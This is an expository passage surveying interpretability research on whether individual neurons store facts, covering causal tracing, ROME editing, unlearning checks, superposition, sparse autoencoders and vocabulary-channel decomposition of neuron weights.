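More recent work gives some support to both sides. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which counts against storage in four neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so their roles can be interpreted even though the fact is spread across them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in response to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and another about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It could score highly on either question, and a researcher who tested only the Gospel question might describe it as a neuron for biblical knowledge.

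### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the place to change a fact is where the model stores it. The study used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at one token position and measures what fraction of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers supply the fact.

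They edited the fact with ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.99 gives 0.97 divided by 0.98, or about 99%.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

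One reason may be that average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. But if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. ROME can add a new association that overrides the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

Hase and colleagues then tried versions of the task that resembled causal tracing more closely. In one, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise added to the subject. Tracing results predicted success in that version, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing can be informative about how a model processes facts even if it doesn't show where to edit them.

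These results concern groups of layers, and a neuron score might do better. In *ACE*, editing worked less well when it left out the layers that neuron scores had picked. But this also made the edit smaller, so a stronger test would edit the same number of low-scoring layers instead. Hase and colleagues suggest that anyone who edits a component to validate a score also ask whether success increases with the score, and whether the same edit would work elsewhere, or even work better there.

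A clean edit also has to change what follows from the fact. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an edit moved the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then answer "Boston" instead of "Dublin" when asked which city Humphrey studied in. Editing methods passed such tests about half the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings. A clean edit also has to leave other facts alone, so an edit that moves Paris out of France shouldn't move Marseille as well.

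Verifying that knowledge has been erased is even harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Similarly, if zeroing a neuron stops a model from giving an answer, the neuron may have been necessary for expressing the fact while other weights still hold it.

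### When the neuron may be the wrong unit

All these claims assume that a single neuron is a sensible unit to describe. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Ablating such a neuron disrupts all its functions at once. It may really affect the probability of "Paris", but if it also affects predictions about chemistry and football, calling it a capitals neuron would be wrong.

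A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing to any other token. Removing one lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by at most 0.1 nats, so none of them looks important. Removing all 50 divides the odds of "Paris" by about 150.

The usual explanation for both problems is superposition, which researchers at Anthropic set out in the Transformer Circuits Thread. In this account, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept, or feature, its own direction across many neurons. The features remain distinguishable because only a few are active at a time. One response is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers can then score and ablate these learned features instead of neurons.

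Learned features also have drawbacks. Arora and colleagues point out that activations reconstructed from these features never match the originals exactly, that one concept may split into several features, and that one feature may absorb part of another. They found neuron circuits for verb agreement that were about as small and accurate as circuits made of learned features.

The case for neurons grew stronger in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image classifier seemed interpretable, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

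In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many expert networks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons.

They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were truly polysemantic. A language model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text is usually about something else. In a more demanding test, they used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations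 and replaced the real ones with the predictions. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the model uses.

Critics have questioned how widely the results apply. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete account of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if a few neurons still determine which of two answers the model gives. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on which prompts researchers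 study. A neuron with one clear role on ordinary text may have another on rare prompts.

A neuron's role on one prompt may be simpler than its overall role. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this holds generally, a score on a single prompt usually reflects one function, and researchers mix functions together when they average scores over different kinds of text.

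Another approach keeps the neuron but splits its weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that strongly affect a few tokens and hardly affect the rest. They call these directions vocabulary channels. After finding one, they exclude its main tokens and search again, 50 times for each vector. If v is a channel of length 1, removing it from a weight vector w leaves

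w − (w · v) v.

They report that removing one channel suppresses one of a neuron's functions and leaves the others mostly intact. They also had a language model describe each channel and write matching examples, then checked whether the examples activated the neuron more than neutral text did. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% of directions from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% by chance. The method is clearly better than the alternatives on this test, but more than half of the channels failed in Gemma-2-2B.

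The finding that one output vector contains several channels seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding, because a neuron always writes its whole output vector. The two results are compatible if most of a neuron's channels are related or weak. In gated models, a neuron's positive and negative activations may also promote different concepts.

If a neuron scores highly on "Paris", removing one of its output channels at a time could show which part of its output matters. This requires rerunning the model without each channel, both on questions about capitals and on other texts that activate the neuron. Measuring the direct effect isn't enough, because a channel that points along the unembedding vector of "Paris" accounts for the neuron's whole direct contribution to that logit by construction.
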